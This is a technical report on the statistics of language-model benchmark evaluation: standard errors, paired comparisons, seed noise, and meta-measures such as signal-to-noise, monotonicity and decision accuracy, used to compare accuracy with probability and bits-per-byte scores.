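Many tests break the assumption that questions are independent by asking several about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so the test provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects for this by treating questions about the same passage as a cluster. On the high-school part of RACE, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the correction raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions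 per passage, it tripled the standard error.

When a model writes its answers, the randomness of sampling adds more noise. Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here *x* is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, which varies because some questions are harder than others. The second part, σ², is the variance of a single sampled answer around that chance. If *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6.

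For a lettered question that needs no written reasoning, a tester can use the model's probability of the correct letter as the score. This removes the second part of the variance, which is two thirds of the total in the example. If the model's owner withholds probabilities, the tester can sample several answers per question and average their scores. Averaging two answers cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half.

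Always taking the most probable letter also removes the randomness of sampling, but Miller warns against doing this just to reduce noise. In a true-or-false test where *x*, the probability of the correct answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it rounds half the scores down to 0 and half up to 1. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single sampled answer. The efficiency formula gives the same ratio, 0.33, for evenly spread margins at 50% accuracy. Rounding can also change the expected score. If *x* is spread evenly from one third to 1, the expected accuracy with sampling is 66.7%, but the most probable answer is right 75% of the time.

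### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find many of the same questions hard. If a benchmark happens to contain a lot of hard questions, both scores fall, but the difference between them may hardly change. A tester can take advantage of this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. The variance of the average difference is then

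$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

Suppose two models get 40% and 43% of the 1,165 questions right. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 2.0 points, too large to rule out chance. If the models' right-or-wrong scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, and the gap is just significant at the 5% level. The gap comes entirely from the roughly 285 questions that only one model gets right, about 160 for the higher-scoring model and 125 for the other.

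Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. If two models' probability scores are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point difference between the models 80% of the time, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, takes about 727 questions. (Miller's own example gives 969 because it uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but under these assumptions the variance is 1/12.) With the right-or-wrong scores from the example above, the formula gives about 2,100.

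Pairing also changes the comparison between accuracy and the mean margin. If one model's margins were all higher by δ, every paired difference would equal δ, and the mean margin would show the improvement without noise. Accuracy would still change only on questions where the margin crossed zero. The Laplace result, in which accuracy does better, therefore applies to scores from separate samples of questions and doesn't automatically apply to two models scored on the same questions.

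### Small margins and random seeds

Pairing can't remove noise from training. Developers start each training run from a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models, which answer some questions differently.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) measured how much each question's score varied between seeds, using eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model and ten checkpoints from each run. They divided this variation by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is accuracy, because right-or-wrong scores vary most when accuracy is near 50%. They also recorded the margin on questions the model got right. The six benchmarks included CommonsenseQA and MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems.

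| Benchmark | Adjusted seed noise | Median margin (nats per character) | Correlation between margin and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.62 | 0.003 | −0.08 |
| PIQA | 0.48 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.42 | 0.012 | −0.18 |
| MathQA | 0.22 | 0.097 | −0.05 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.404 | −0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.20 | 0.331 | −0.41 |

The three noisiest benchmarks have the smallest margins. Haupt and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from distractors to which the model gives almost as much probability as the correct answer, so a small change in the probabilities can alter its choice. This explanation fits HellaSwag, whose creators selected wrong endings to fool a classifier.

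Comparing benchmarks gives better support for a link between small margins and noise than comparing questions does. On MMLU, questions with small margins were clearly noisier, but on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge the correlation was close to zero or weak. Haupt and colleagues suggest that nearly all the margins on HellaSwag are too small to separate noisy questions from less noisy ones. Some of the difference between MMLU and HellaSwag may also be due to answer length alone, since a gap of 0.4 nats is 0.4 per character between one-letter answers but only 0.004 between endings of 100 characters.

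Seed noise can also be low because a benchmark is too hard for the models being tested. On MMLU, the model got most questions wrong, and it tended to get the same ones wrong with every seed.

Nor do small margins make a benchmark useless, because they also make accuracy respond more to a real improvement. Suppose a new seed adds an independent, normally distributed amount to each margin, with a standard deviation τ that is small compared with *s*. The resulting noise in accuracy grows with the square root of *f*(0), while the response to a uniform improvement grows with *f*(0) itself. More margins near zero therefore help on balance. Compared with the mean margin on the same questions, the efficiency of accuracy is now about

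$$\sqrt{\pi}\;\tau f(0)$$

For normally distributed margins centred on zero, with τ equal to a fifth of *s*, this is 0.14, so accuracy would need about seven times as many questions. This estimate holds only if the seed affects each question independently. If one run learns less chemistry than another, its chemistry margins all fall together, and adding more chemistry questions won't average out the difference under either score.

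## How can two scoring metrics be compared fairly?

A developer can quickly compute a dozen scores from the stored log-likelihoods of every option, but choosing between the scores is harder because they have different scales. For example, the same model may have an accuracy of 40% and give the correct answer a probability of 0.27 among the options. A meta-measure rates all the scores on the same property, such as how steadily they rise during training or how clearly they separate one model from another.

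The invented figures below are enough to work through the common meta-measures. They give the accuracy, in per cent, of three small models on a four-option test at five checkpoints. The models are trained on different datasets, and chance accuracy is 25%.

| Model | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 31 | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| B | 27 | 32 | 38 | 37 | 39 |
| C | 26 | 30 | 33 | 32 | 34 |

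### Signal-to-noise ratio

Two different quantities go by this name. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, train several copies of one model that differ only in their random seeds. They divide the average score of the copies by the standard deviation between them:

$$\text{mean over standard deviation} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma_{\text{seeds}}}$$

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compare different models instead. Their signal is the largest gap between any two models, and their noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide each by a mean score:

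$$\text{spread over noise} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|s_j - s_k| \,/\, \bar{s}}{\sigma_{\text{checkpoints}} \,/\, \bar{s}_{\text{checkpoints}}}$$

In the table, each model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point over its last three checkpoints, and the final scores are at most 5 points apart. The ratio of spread to noise is 4.9, because the two means nearly cancel. For model B, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 38, using checkpoints in place of seeds.

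Now suppose the developer adds 100 to every score. The models and the gaps between their scores stay the same. The ratio of spread to noise stays at about 5, but the ratio of mean to standard deviation rises from 38 to 138.

Spread over noise has weaknesses too. The largest gap between models' scores tends to grow with the number of models. If scores are normally distributed, the gap averages 2.8 standard deviations with eight models and 3.9 with 25, so ratios from different sets of models aren't comparable. Variation between checkpoints also includes real learning. A score that rises by one point per checkpoint, with no noise, has a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five checkpoints. A handful of checkpoints gives only a rough estimate of noise. Heineman and colleagues needed about 20 checkpoints to get within 20% on most benchmarks.

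Neither ratio covers every kind of noise. Seeds and checkpoints capture only training noise, because every model answers the same questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), that noise can exceed the signal over a small number of training steps. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds, less than the 1.4 points calculated earlier for the choice of questions.

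### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the rank correlation between a model's score and its progress through training, averaged over models. Madaan and colleagues use Kendall's tau. For every pair of checkpoints, it checks whether the later one has the higher score. With *C* pairs in the expected order and *D* in the opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Each model in the table has one pair out of ten in the wrong order, so its monotonicity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a collection of training text in many languages, uses Spearman's coefficient instead. With $d_i$ for the difference between a checkpoint's place in time and its place by score, the formula is

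$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It gives 0.9 for the same three models, so readers can't compare monotonicity values from two papers without checking which coefficient each paper used.

*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) invited entrants to design tests for the early stages of training. It sets negative values of Spearman's coefficient to zero, then averages the result with autocorrelation, the correlation between the series of scores and a copy of itself shifted by a few checkpoints. Autocorrelation is high for any smooth curve, including one that falls throughout training.

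High monotonicity shows that a score tracks something that grows with training, which could be knowledge of science but could also be fluency in English. Even the number of training steps completed, used as a score, would have perfect monotonicity and no noise, though it doesn't measure what the model knows.

### Non-randomness

Non-randomness measures how far the best model has got from guessing, in units of noise:

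$$\text{non-randomness} = \frac{\max_m s_m - b}{\sigma}$$

Here *b* is the chance level. In the table, the result is (39 − 25)/1 = 14. *FineWeb2* estimates the noise from four models trained with different seeds, and Qian and colleagues estimate it from each model's last five checkpoints. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result, because the chance level also rises by 100.

With *n* options, the chance level is 1/*n* for both accuracy and probability among the options. For answer probability, Qian and colleagues use zero, which is about what a model producing random text would get. But a model that writes good English would give "carbon dioxide" some probability even if it knew nothing about plants. On the plant question from the earlier sections, the answer probability per character is 0.779 for the correct option and averages 0.655 over all four, which is the expected score if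 the answer key were drawn at random. With a baseline of zero, most of the distance from chance therefore has nothing to do with picking the right option.

### Ranking consistency

Ranking consistency is the average of Kendall's tau between the rankings of the models at neighbouring checkpoints. With $\pi_t$ for the ranking at checkpoint *t* and *T* checkpoints in all,

$$\text{ranking consistency} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \tau(\pi_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

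Researchers usually leave out the early part of training, when rankings are unstable. Over the last three checkpoints in the table, A and B swap places twice while C stays last. Each time, two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so the ranking consistency is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

A high average agreement between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints doesn't prove that early results on a task predict later ones, because small changes can add up. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, nevertheless treats a value near 1 as proof. Suppose there are five models, and at each step two that are next to each other in the ranking swap places, until the order has completely reversed after ten steps. Each step keeps nine of the ten pairs in order and scores 0.8, so the average is 0.8 despite the reversal. Yagoubi and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a ranking from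 the scores between 100 and 200 billion training tokens and comparing every later checkpoint with it, up to a trillion tokens.

Low ranking consistency may not mean the score is flawed either. If A and B are equally good, an accurate score won't keep them in the same order. *FineWeb2* reports ranking consistency but doesn't use it to select tasks, because it found no reliable cut-off.

### Decision accuracy and prediction error

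The remaining meta-measures test a score against large models. Decision accuracy is the share of model pairs that a small experiment ranks in the same order as the large one, so with *C* pairs in agreement and *D* in disagreement it is

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{C}{C + D}$$

Suppose large models trained on the same three datasets score 61% (A), 66% (B) and 63% (C). The small models put B first, then A, then C. They are right that B beats A and C but wrong about A and C, so decision accuracy is 2/3. If there are no ties, it contains the same information as Kendall's tau between the two rankings:

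$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} = 2 \times \text{decision accuracy} - 1$$

A decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6, and 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing at random on each pair, corresponds to a tau of 0.

The formula doesn't specify which score to use for the large models. Heineman and colleagues use the same score at both sizes, so bits per byte on small models is judged by how well it predicts bits per byte on large ones, and likewise for accuracy. A score could do well under this definition because it consistently reflects something irrelevant, such as how closely the style of the training text resembles the style of the answers. For a fair comparison, all the candidate scores must predict the same target. Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide study uses the large models' accuracy as that target.

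Scaling-law prediction error applies when a developer wants the large model's actual score and not just its rank. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that relates performance to model size and training data. Heineman and colleagues fit one in two steps. The first predicts the loss on the correct answers, *L*, from the number of parameters, *N*, and training tokens, *D*. The second converts that loss to a score with an S-shaped curve:

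$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

All the letters except *N*, *D* and *L* are constants that the fit determines. The error is then

$$\text{prediction error} = \frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{|\text{actual score}|}$$

Dividing the error by the actual score brings back the problem with constants. Suppose that on a four-option test, where chance is 0.25, the predicted probability among the options is 0.26 and the actual value is 0.27. The error is only 3.7% of the actual score, but it is half of the actual improvement over chance. If predicted accuracy is 50% and actual accuracy is 60%, the error is 16.7% of the actual score, but less than a third of the improvement.

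### Ten models that differ only in their seeds

Madaan and colleagues provide a good test case, because developers often cite their study as a reason to prefer probabilities to accuracy. They trained ten models with seven billion parameters and the architecture of Llama 2. Each read the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, starting from different initial parameters. They saved 21 checkpoints per model and scored them with both accuracy and a probability. These are their results for the final checkpoints:

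| Benchmark | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean probability | Accuracy, mean over standard deviation | Probability, mean over standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.08 | 0.2833 | 608 | 1,921 |
| PIQA | 76.93 | 0.5168 | 199 | 1,641 |
| COPA | 78.80 | 0.5376 | 39 | 662 |
| SocialIQA | 46.69 | 0.3656 | 92 | 387 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.71 | 0.2684 | 46 | 382 |
| MMLU, cloze | 37.47 | 0.2698 | 303 | 678 |
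| MMLU, lettered | 25.86 | 0.2511 | 52 | 348 |
| AGIEval | 23.44 | 0.2267 | 25 | 255 |

Chance performance can inflate the ratio of score to noise, which the paper uses to suggest that continuous scores may be better for comparing models. The ratio for the probability is between 2 and 17 times as high as the ratio for accuracy. On lettered MMLU, the probability has a ratio of 348, although the models are practically guessing. Nearly all of the mean probability of 0.2511 is the 0.25 that a model would average by chance, and this constant raises the numerator without adding to the noise.

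Subtracting chance from the mean removes the constant, provided the chance level is known. Madaan and colleagues don't give a chance level for their probability metric, which they describe as the probability of the "predicted answer" in the appendix but of the "correct answer" in a figure caption. It is probably the correct option's share of the total probability given to the options, for which chance is 1/*n*, because the reported values lie just above 0.25 on the four-option tests, 0.333 on SocialIQA and 0.5 on PIQA and COPA. If the metric were the share of the model's top choice, a guessing model would normally score well above 1/*n*, since one letter is always somewhat more probable than the others.

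AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, offers a further check because some of its questions have four options and others have five. Goliakova and colleagues count 1,283 four-option questions and 1,263 five-option questions, and the total of 2,546 matches the size of Madaan and colleagues' set. With this mix, the chance level is 0.225, and the mean probability is 0.227.

The next table gives the mean minus chance, divided by the standard deviation. We calculated these values for this report from the published means and ratios.

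| Benchmark | Accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 391 | 226 |
| MMLU, cloze | 101 | 50 |
| PIQA | 70 | 53 |
| SocialIQA | 26 | 34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 17 | 26 |
| COPA | 14 | 46 |
| MMLU, lettered | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| AGIEval | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The probability no longer has a general advantage. It does better than accuracy on four of the eight benchmarks and worse on the other four. Most of the remaining differences could be due to chance, because ten seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the two estimates were independent, one would have to be about twice the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only COPA clearly exceeds that ratio, and cloze MMLU is borderline. COPA has just 100 questions, so one changed answer moves accuracy by a percentage point, and it makes sense that a continuous score would help most there.

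The result also depends heavily on the chance level used. Madaan and colleagues list 20% for AGIEval, as if every question had five options. With that figure, the ratio for the probability would be 30 instead of 1.7.

The paper's monotonicity results are better evidence in favor of answer probability, because adding a constant to a score can't change a rank correlation. Switching from accuracy to probability raises the correlation from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA, from 0.66 to 0.81 on SocialIQA and from 0.87 to 0.93 on PIQA. On HellaSwag both scores reach 0.99. The paper states that probability does better on every benchmark, but its table lists 0.29 for probability and 0.37 for accuracy on AGIEval.

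The format of the prompt mattered far more than the choice between accuracy and probability. On MMLU, the monotonicity of accuracy was 0.09 with letters and 0.95 in cloze format, and the distance from chance was 1.7 with letters and 101 in cloze format. Cloze format had this advantage only earlier in training. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its lettered score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% in cloze format. They still recommend cloze scoring for small training experiments, partly because scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models.

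*FineWeb2* still uses mean over standard deviation and generally requires a value of at least 20 for a multiple-choice task. Lettered MMLU meets that threshold in Madaan and colleagues' experiment even though the models are guessing. *FineWeb2* also requires a non-randomness of 3 and a monotonicity of 0.5, which should exclude such cases. The measures can rank tasks differently. Among *FineWeb2*'s French tasks, a translated MMLU has a higher mean over standard deviation than a translated HellaSwag (108 against 71) but a much lower non-randomness (11.0 against 30.8).

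### Stability when the options change places

A score can also be judged by whether it predicts unstable answers. Goliakova and colleagues tested this with ten models of under ten billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 17 tasks in lettered format, 12 of them MMLU subjects, and ran every question with its options in every possible order, which takes 120 runs for a question with five options.

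Their fluctuation rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its answer at least once. For one question asked in *R* orders, with $m_j$ for the option chosen in order *j*,

$$\text{fluctuation} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}[m_1 = m_j]$$

The product is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 otherwise. Because running all the orders takes a lot of compute, the study tests which score from a few orders best predicts the fluctuation rate across all of them. It also tests how well each score reflects accuracy in the original order, since a score that measured only stability would be a poor indicator of knowledge.

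Worst accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tested. A model with an average accuracy of 50% might always get the same half of the questions right, or it might get every question right in half of the orders. Its worst accuracy would be 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target that a fitted line accounts for. The target in the first two columns is the full fluctuation rate. The last column combines that rate with original accuracy.

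| Score | Original and reversed order | All rotations | All rotations, both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| Probability of the correct letter | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Brier score | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.887 |
| Entropy | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.642 |
| Worst accuracy | 0.870 | 0.923 | 0.942 |
| Fluctuation in these orders | 0.829 | 0.953 | 0.925 |

Probability is the best predictor when the tester has only the original order, and extra orders don't improve its predictions. With rotations, the fluctuation rate over those few orders best predicts the full fluctuation rate, and worst accuracy does best on both targets together. Measuring fluctuation directly from two random orders works poorly, with an R² of 0.479.

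These correlations are less impressive than they look, because plain accuracy also predicts fluctuation well. Each data point is one model on one task, and a model that can answer the questions tends to give the same answers whatever the order of the options, while one that is guessing switches. Showing that probability adds information about stability would require comparing models with the same accuracy. The last two scores also correlate with fluctuation partly by construction, since a model that changes its answer within the rotations has also changed it within the full set of orders.

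The number of options also affects the target. A model answering at random would change its answer on half of WinoGrande's questions, whose options can be ordered only two ways, and on nearly every question with five options. Goliakova and colleagues note that WinoGrande's results lie far from the general trend for several scores. They changed only the order of the options, so the results may not carry over to rewording the question or replacing the option letters.

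### A procedure for comparing scores

The following steps avoid the problems above, at little cost beyond the runs a developer would need anyway.

1. Fix the decision and the target before looking at any results. If the purpose is to choose training data, the target might be the accuracy of the large models in lettered format. Every candidate score then has to predict that target, including scores that would predict themselves more easily.

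2. Store each option's log-likelihood with and without the question, its length in tokens, characters and bytes, and the answer key. Compute all the scores from the same run, so that they can't differ because of the solved examples or the software. Cloze and lettered formats need separate runs, but with the same questions and checkpoints. Saving the raw values pays off: Qian and colleagues spent about 11,000 hours of processor time on running their small models and five minutes on computing the meta-measures.

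3. Find each score's baseline by recomputing it with a randomly drawn answer key, and average over many draws. For accuracy and probability among the options, this gives 1/*n*, which also checks the software. For answer probability, it shows how much of the score comes from making any of the options probable.

4. Resample the questions. Draw a new set of the same size from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recompute the meta-measure for both scores on that set. Record the difference, repeat this a thousand times or so, and see whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero. Questions about the same passage should stay together.

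5. Resample the models too, since a score may do well only on the particular models tested. With 25 training datasets there are 300 pairs, but each dataset appears in 24 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the result look far too certain. Draw whole datasets instead, keep all the seeds and checkpoints of each one together, and leave out pairs that match a dataset with itself.

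6. Report several meta-measures, with signal and noise shown separately. Qian and colleagues found that taking a model's best result over several prompts, instead of the average, raised non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. Part of that gain is automatic, because the best of several results is higher than their average even for a model that is guessing, while the chance level in the formula stays where it was.

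7. Test the winner on benchmarks and models that played no part in choosing it. Qian and colleagues compared up to 1,488 combinations of score, format and other settings, and the best of so many will owe some of its lead to luck.

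## Which scores follow training progress most clearly?

In small models, scores based on the probability of the correct answer rise more steadily during training than accuracy does, and they usually separate training datasets more clearly. Heineman et al. and Qian et al. both found this. It is less clear whether these scores also predict which dataset will produce the more accurate large model. Much of their advantage over accuracy disappears in models of seven billion parameters or more.

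### Signal and noise in 465 models

Heineman and colleagues tested 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming on 465 models. Of these models, 225 came from the DataDecide study, which trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets. The rest included 73 open models from other developers, late checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models, and 20 new models that differed only in their random seed or the order of their training text.

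To define its signal-to-noise ratio, "Signal and Noise" compared four measures of noise: variation between seeds, between data orders, between checkpoints over a whole training run, and between the last few checkpoints. The last needs no extra training, and across benchmarks it followed the other three closely, with an R² of 0.82 to 0.95. For the signal, the paper compared about 20 measures of spread and used the one whose ratio to noise best predicted decision accuracy.

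The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, though neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. This correlation is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose their measure of spread by how well it predicted decision accuracy. In the appendix's comparison of all the measures, the chosen one accounts for 57% of the variation in decision accuracy, while a correlation of 0.791 implies 63%. The choice of measure matters little, though, since the standard deviation divided by the mean does almost as well.

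### Bits per byte against accuracy

Heineman and colleagues then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte. The table gives their results for the multiple-choice tasks, with accuracy before the arrow and bits per byte after it. The signal-to-noise ratios are for one-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of one-billion-parameter models. The forecast error is a percentage of the actual score and comes from a scaling law that predicts the score of OLMo 2 13B from much smaller models.

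| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) | Forecast error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 → 64.6 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 5.3 → 0.8 |
| AutoBencher | 15.9 → 31.3 | 89.3 → 89.3 | 0.2 → 4.5 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3 → 95.3 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 11.0 → 27.6 | 83.0 → 89.0 | 2.7 → 1.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0 → 92.0 | 4.3 → 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3 → 95.0 | 9.7 → 2.1 |
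| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7 → 65.7 | 3.6 → 5.9 |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 → 48.0 | 55.0 → 80.0 | 0.4 → 1.9 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 → 3.6 | 49.7 → 75.0 | 10.3 → 0.9 |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3 → 72.7 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
| MedMCQA | 3.5 → 29.5 | 60.3 → 86.7 | 8.8 → 4.6 |
| AGIEval | 2.5 → 19.5 | 58.7 → 88.0 | 13.7 → 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.1 → 24.2 | 65.7 → 82.7 | 7.7 → 3.3 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 → 64.8 | 47.7 → 62.3 | 5.1 → 6.6 |

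(MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MedMCQA has medical questions, and AutoBencher is a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles.)

The signal-to-noise ratio improves on every task except WinoGrande. Decision accuracy improves on ten of the 14 tasks, stays level on two and falls on CommonsenseQA and PIQA. The fall on PIQA is two of 300 model pairs, while the gain on HellaSwag is 63.

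A higher signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions, however. Across the 14 tasks in the table, the rank correlation between the ratio and decision accuracy is about 0.82 when models are scored by accuracy, but about 0.01 when they are scored by bits per byte. (Heineman and colleagues calculated their correlation of 0.791 from the ratios of the small models, so it isn't directly comparable to the correlations here.) With bits per byte, BoolQ has the highest ratio but the lowest decision accuracy, while HellaSwag has one of the lowest ratios and the highest decision accuracy. On BoolQ, models may differ consistently in how probable they make the words "yes" and "no" after a question without differing much in how well they read the passage.

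### When the forecasts got worse

Bits per byte was harder to forecast than accuracy on five of the tasks, including PIQA and SocialIQA. On SocialIQA, the 0.4% error for accuracy looks like luck, because the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B varied by about 1.2% between its last checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues make the general point that a forecast's error can be smaller than the noise in its target only by chance.

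Comparing relative errors favors accuracy on PIQA, because guessing alone would get half the questions right. The 13-billion-parameter model gets about 82% right, so a relative error of 0.5% is about 0.4 points. That is about 1.3% of the 32 points above chance, the same as the relative error for bits per byte. The comparison is still rough, because bits per byte has no equally clear chance level to subtract.

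The paper's appendix has a second set of forecasts with different errors. In this set, bits per byte has a slightly lower error than accuracy on SocialIQA (0.74% against 0.80%) and a higher error on HellaSwag (1.16% against 0.37%), the reverse of the table above. Forecasts for PIQA, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ are worse with bits per byte in both sets. All these forecasts are for a single large model, so differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence of which score is easier to predict.

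### Does bits per byte predict anything besides itself?

Heineman and colleagues use the same score for small and large models, so the 95.3% for HellaSwag measures how well small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte, not how well it predicts which large model will be more accurate.

The missing figure is how often bits per byte and accuracy agree about which of two large models is better. Call that share *a*, and call the decision accuracy of bits per byte *d*. The small models' bits per byte match the large models' accuracy on a pair if both links hold or both fail, so without ties

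$$a + d - 1 \;\le\; \text{decision accuracy for accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |a - d|$$

On HellaSwag, *d* is 0.953, so the result must lie within 4.7 points of *a*. Small-model accuracy already predicts large-model accuracy on 74.3% of the pairs. Bits per byte would beat that if *a* were above 79%, and couldn't if *a* were below 69.6%. Heineman and colleagues' comparison doesn't give *a*, so we can't tell whether the 21-point gain is an improvement for someone who cares about accuracy.

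The forecast errors have a similar problem. The scaling law's first step predicts a loss that is essentially the same as bits per byte, so forecasting bits per byte takes only that step. A developer who wants to know the large model's accuracy still has to convert the loss to accuracy.

This matters because developers now use bits per byte to choose training data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters on three billion tokens each, varying the mixture of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average. If part of that average reflects how closely the training text resembles the wording of the answers, the search will also select for that resemblance. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*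 (2026) also reports bits per byte on its 19 tasks, arguing that the score stays informative when accuracy is near chance. That is a good reason to look at the score, but it doesn't show how much of the information concerns the ability to choose the right answer.

### Averaging checkpoints instead

Developers can also reduce noise without switching to a different score, by averaging the results of a model's last few checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues did this with five checkpoints, using models of 60 million parameters to predict the ranking at one billion. The table shows decision accuracy before and after they averaged results for both the small and large models.

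| Task | Accuracy | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 71.1 → 72.3 | 92.4 → 94.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 → 82.0 | 94.6 → 94.7 |
| PIQA | 72.8 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 72.0 |
| Average of 19 knowledge tasks | 70.7 → 78.0 | 71.4 → 71.7 |

Averaging checkpoints helps little on individual tasks. For the average of 19 tasks, some of which require written answers rather than choices, it raises the usual scores by seven points and puts them ahead of bits per byte. A developer who already combines many tasks may therefore gain more from averaging checkpoints than from switching to bits per byte, at least when trying to predict the same combined score in a larger model.

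When they kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with the whole test. Half of the 20 subjects with the most answer-key errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so at least some of the noise probably comes from bad questions.

### Eight choices and 26 small models

Qian and colleagues compared whole testing setups instead of single scores. They trained 26 two-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The text came from web collections or from machine translations of English. They tested 11 checkpoints of each model on 80 tasks.

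Their setups vary in eight ways: the number of solved examples, the number of prompts, the rescaling of scores, the averaging over tasks, the prompt format, the correction for length or wording, the score itself, and the way a model writes free answers. To judge one choice, they compared pairs of setups that differed only in that choice and recorded which did better on monotonicity, non-randomness and ranking consistency. An option's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

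Answer probability won 93% of its comparisons and accuracy won 6%. Answer probability's win rate was 92% for monotonicity, 95% for non-randomness and 92% for ranking consistency. This result is not fully independent of Heineman and colleagues' result, because in Finnish, French and Spanish the study includes answer probability only in its per-character form, which for one question is another way of writing bits per byte. The study tested probability among the options only in Norwegian, where it ranked between answer probability and accuracy, so there is much less evidence about continuous scores that use the distractors.

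The cloze format won 76% of its comparisons and the lettered format won 20%. On monotonicity, lettered setups won only 2%. This part of the study covers Finnish and Norwegian, because the French and Spanish tests have no alternative formats. The hybrid format, available only in Norwegian, came between the other two.

No correction option was best on every measure. Dividing by the number of characters did best overall, though its win rate was only 55%. It was strongest on monotonicity, while uncorrected scores were strongest on ranking consistency. PMI was strongest on non-randomness but had a win rate of only 18% on monotonicity, so it moved scores further from chance but made the models' progress less steady. Five solved examples beat none in 70% of comparisons, and several prompts usually beat one.

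Choosing the best option for each aspect separately gave a setup that ranked sixth among the 264 available in all four languages, so developers don't seem to lose much by making the choices one at a time.

### Two setups that reverse a ranking

These decisions can matter a lot. For example, Qian and colleagues ranked the six Norwegian models with two setups. Both setups used five solved examples and took the best result over several prompts.

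| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | cloze | lettered |
| Score | accuracy | answer probability |
| Correction | none | per character |
| Rescaling | corrected for chance | standard deviations from the mean |
| Averaging | over task categories | over tasks |

The final rankings under setups A and B had a Kendall's tau of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models switched order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

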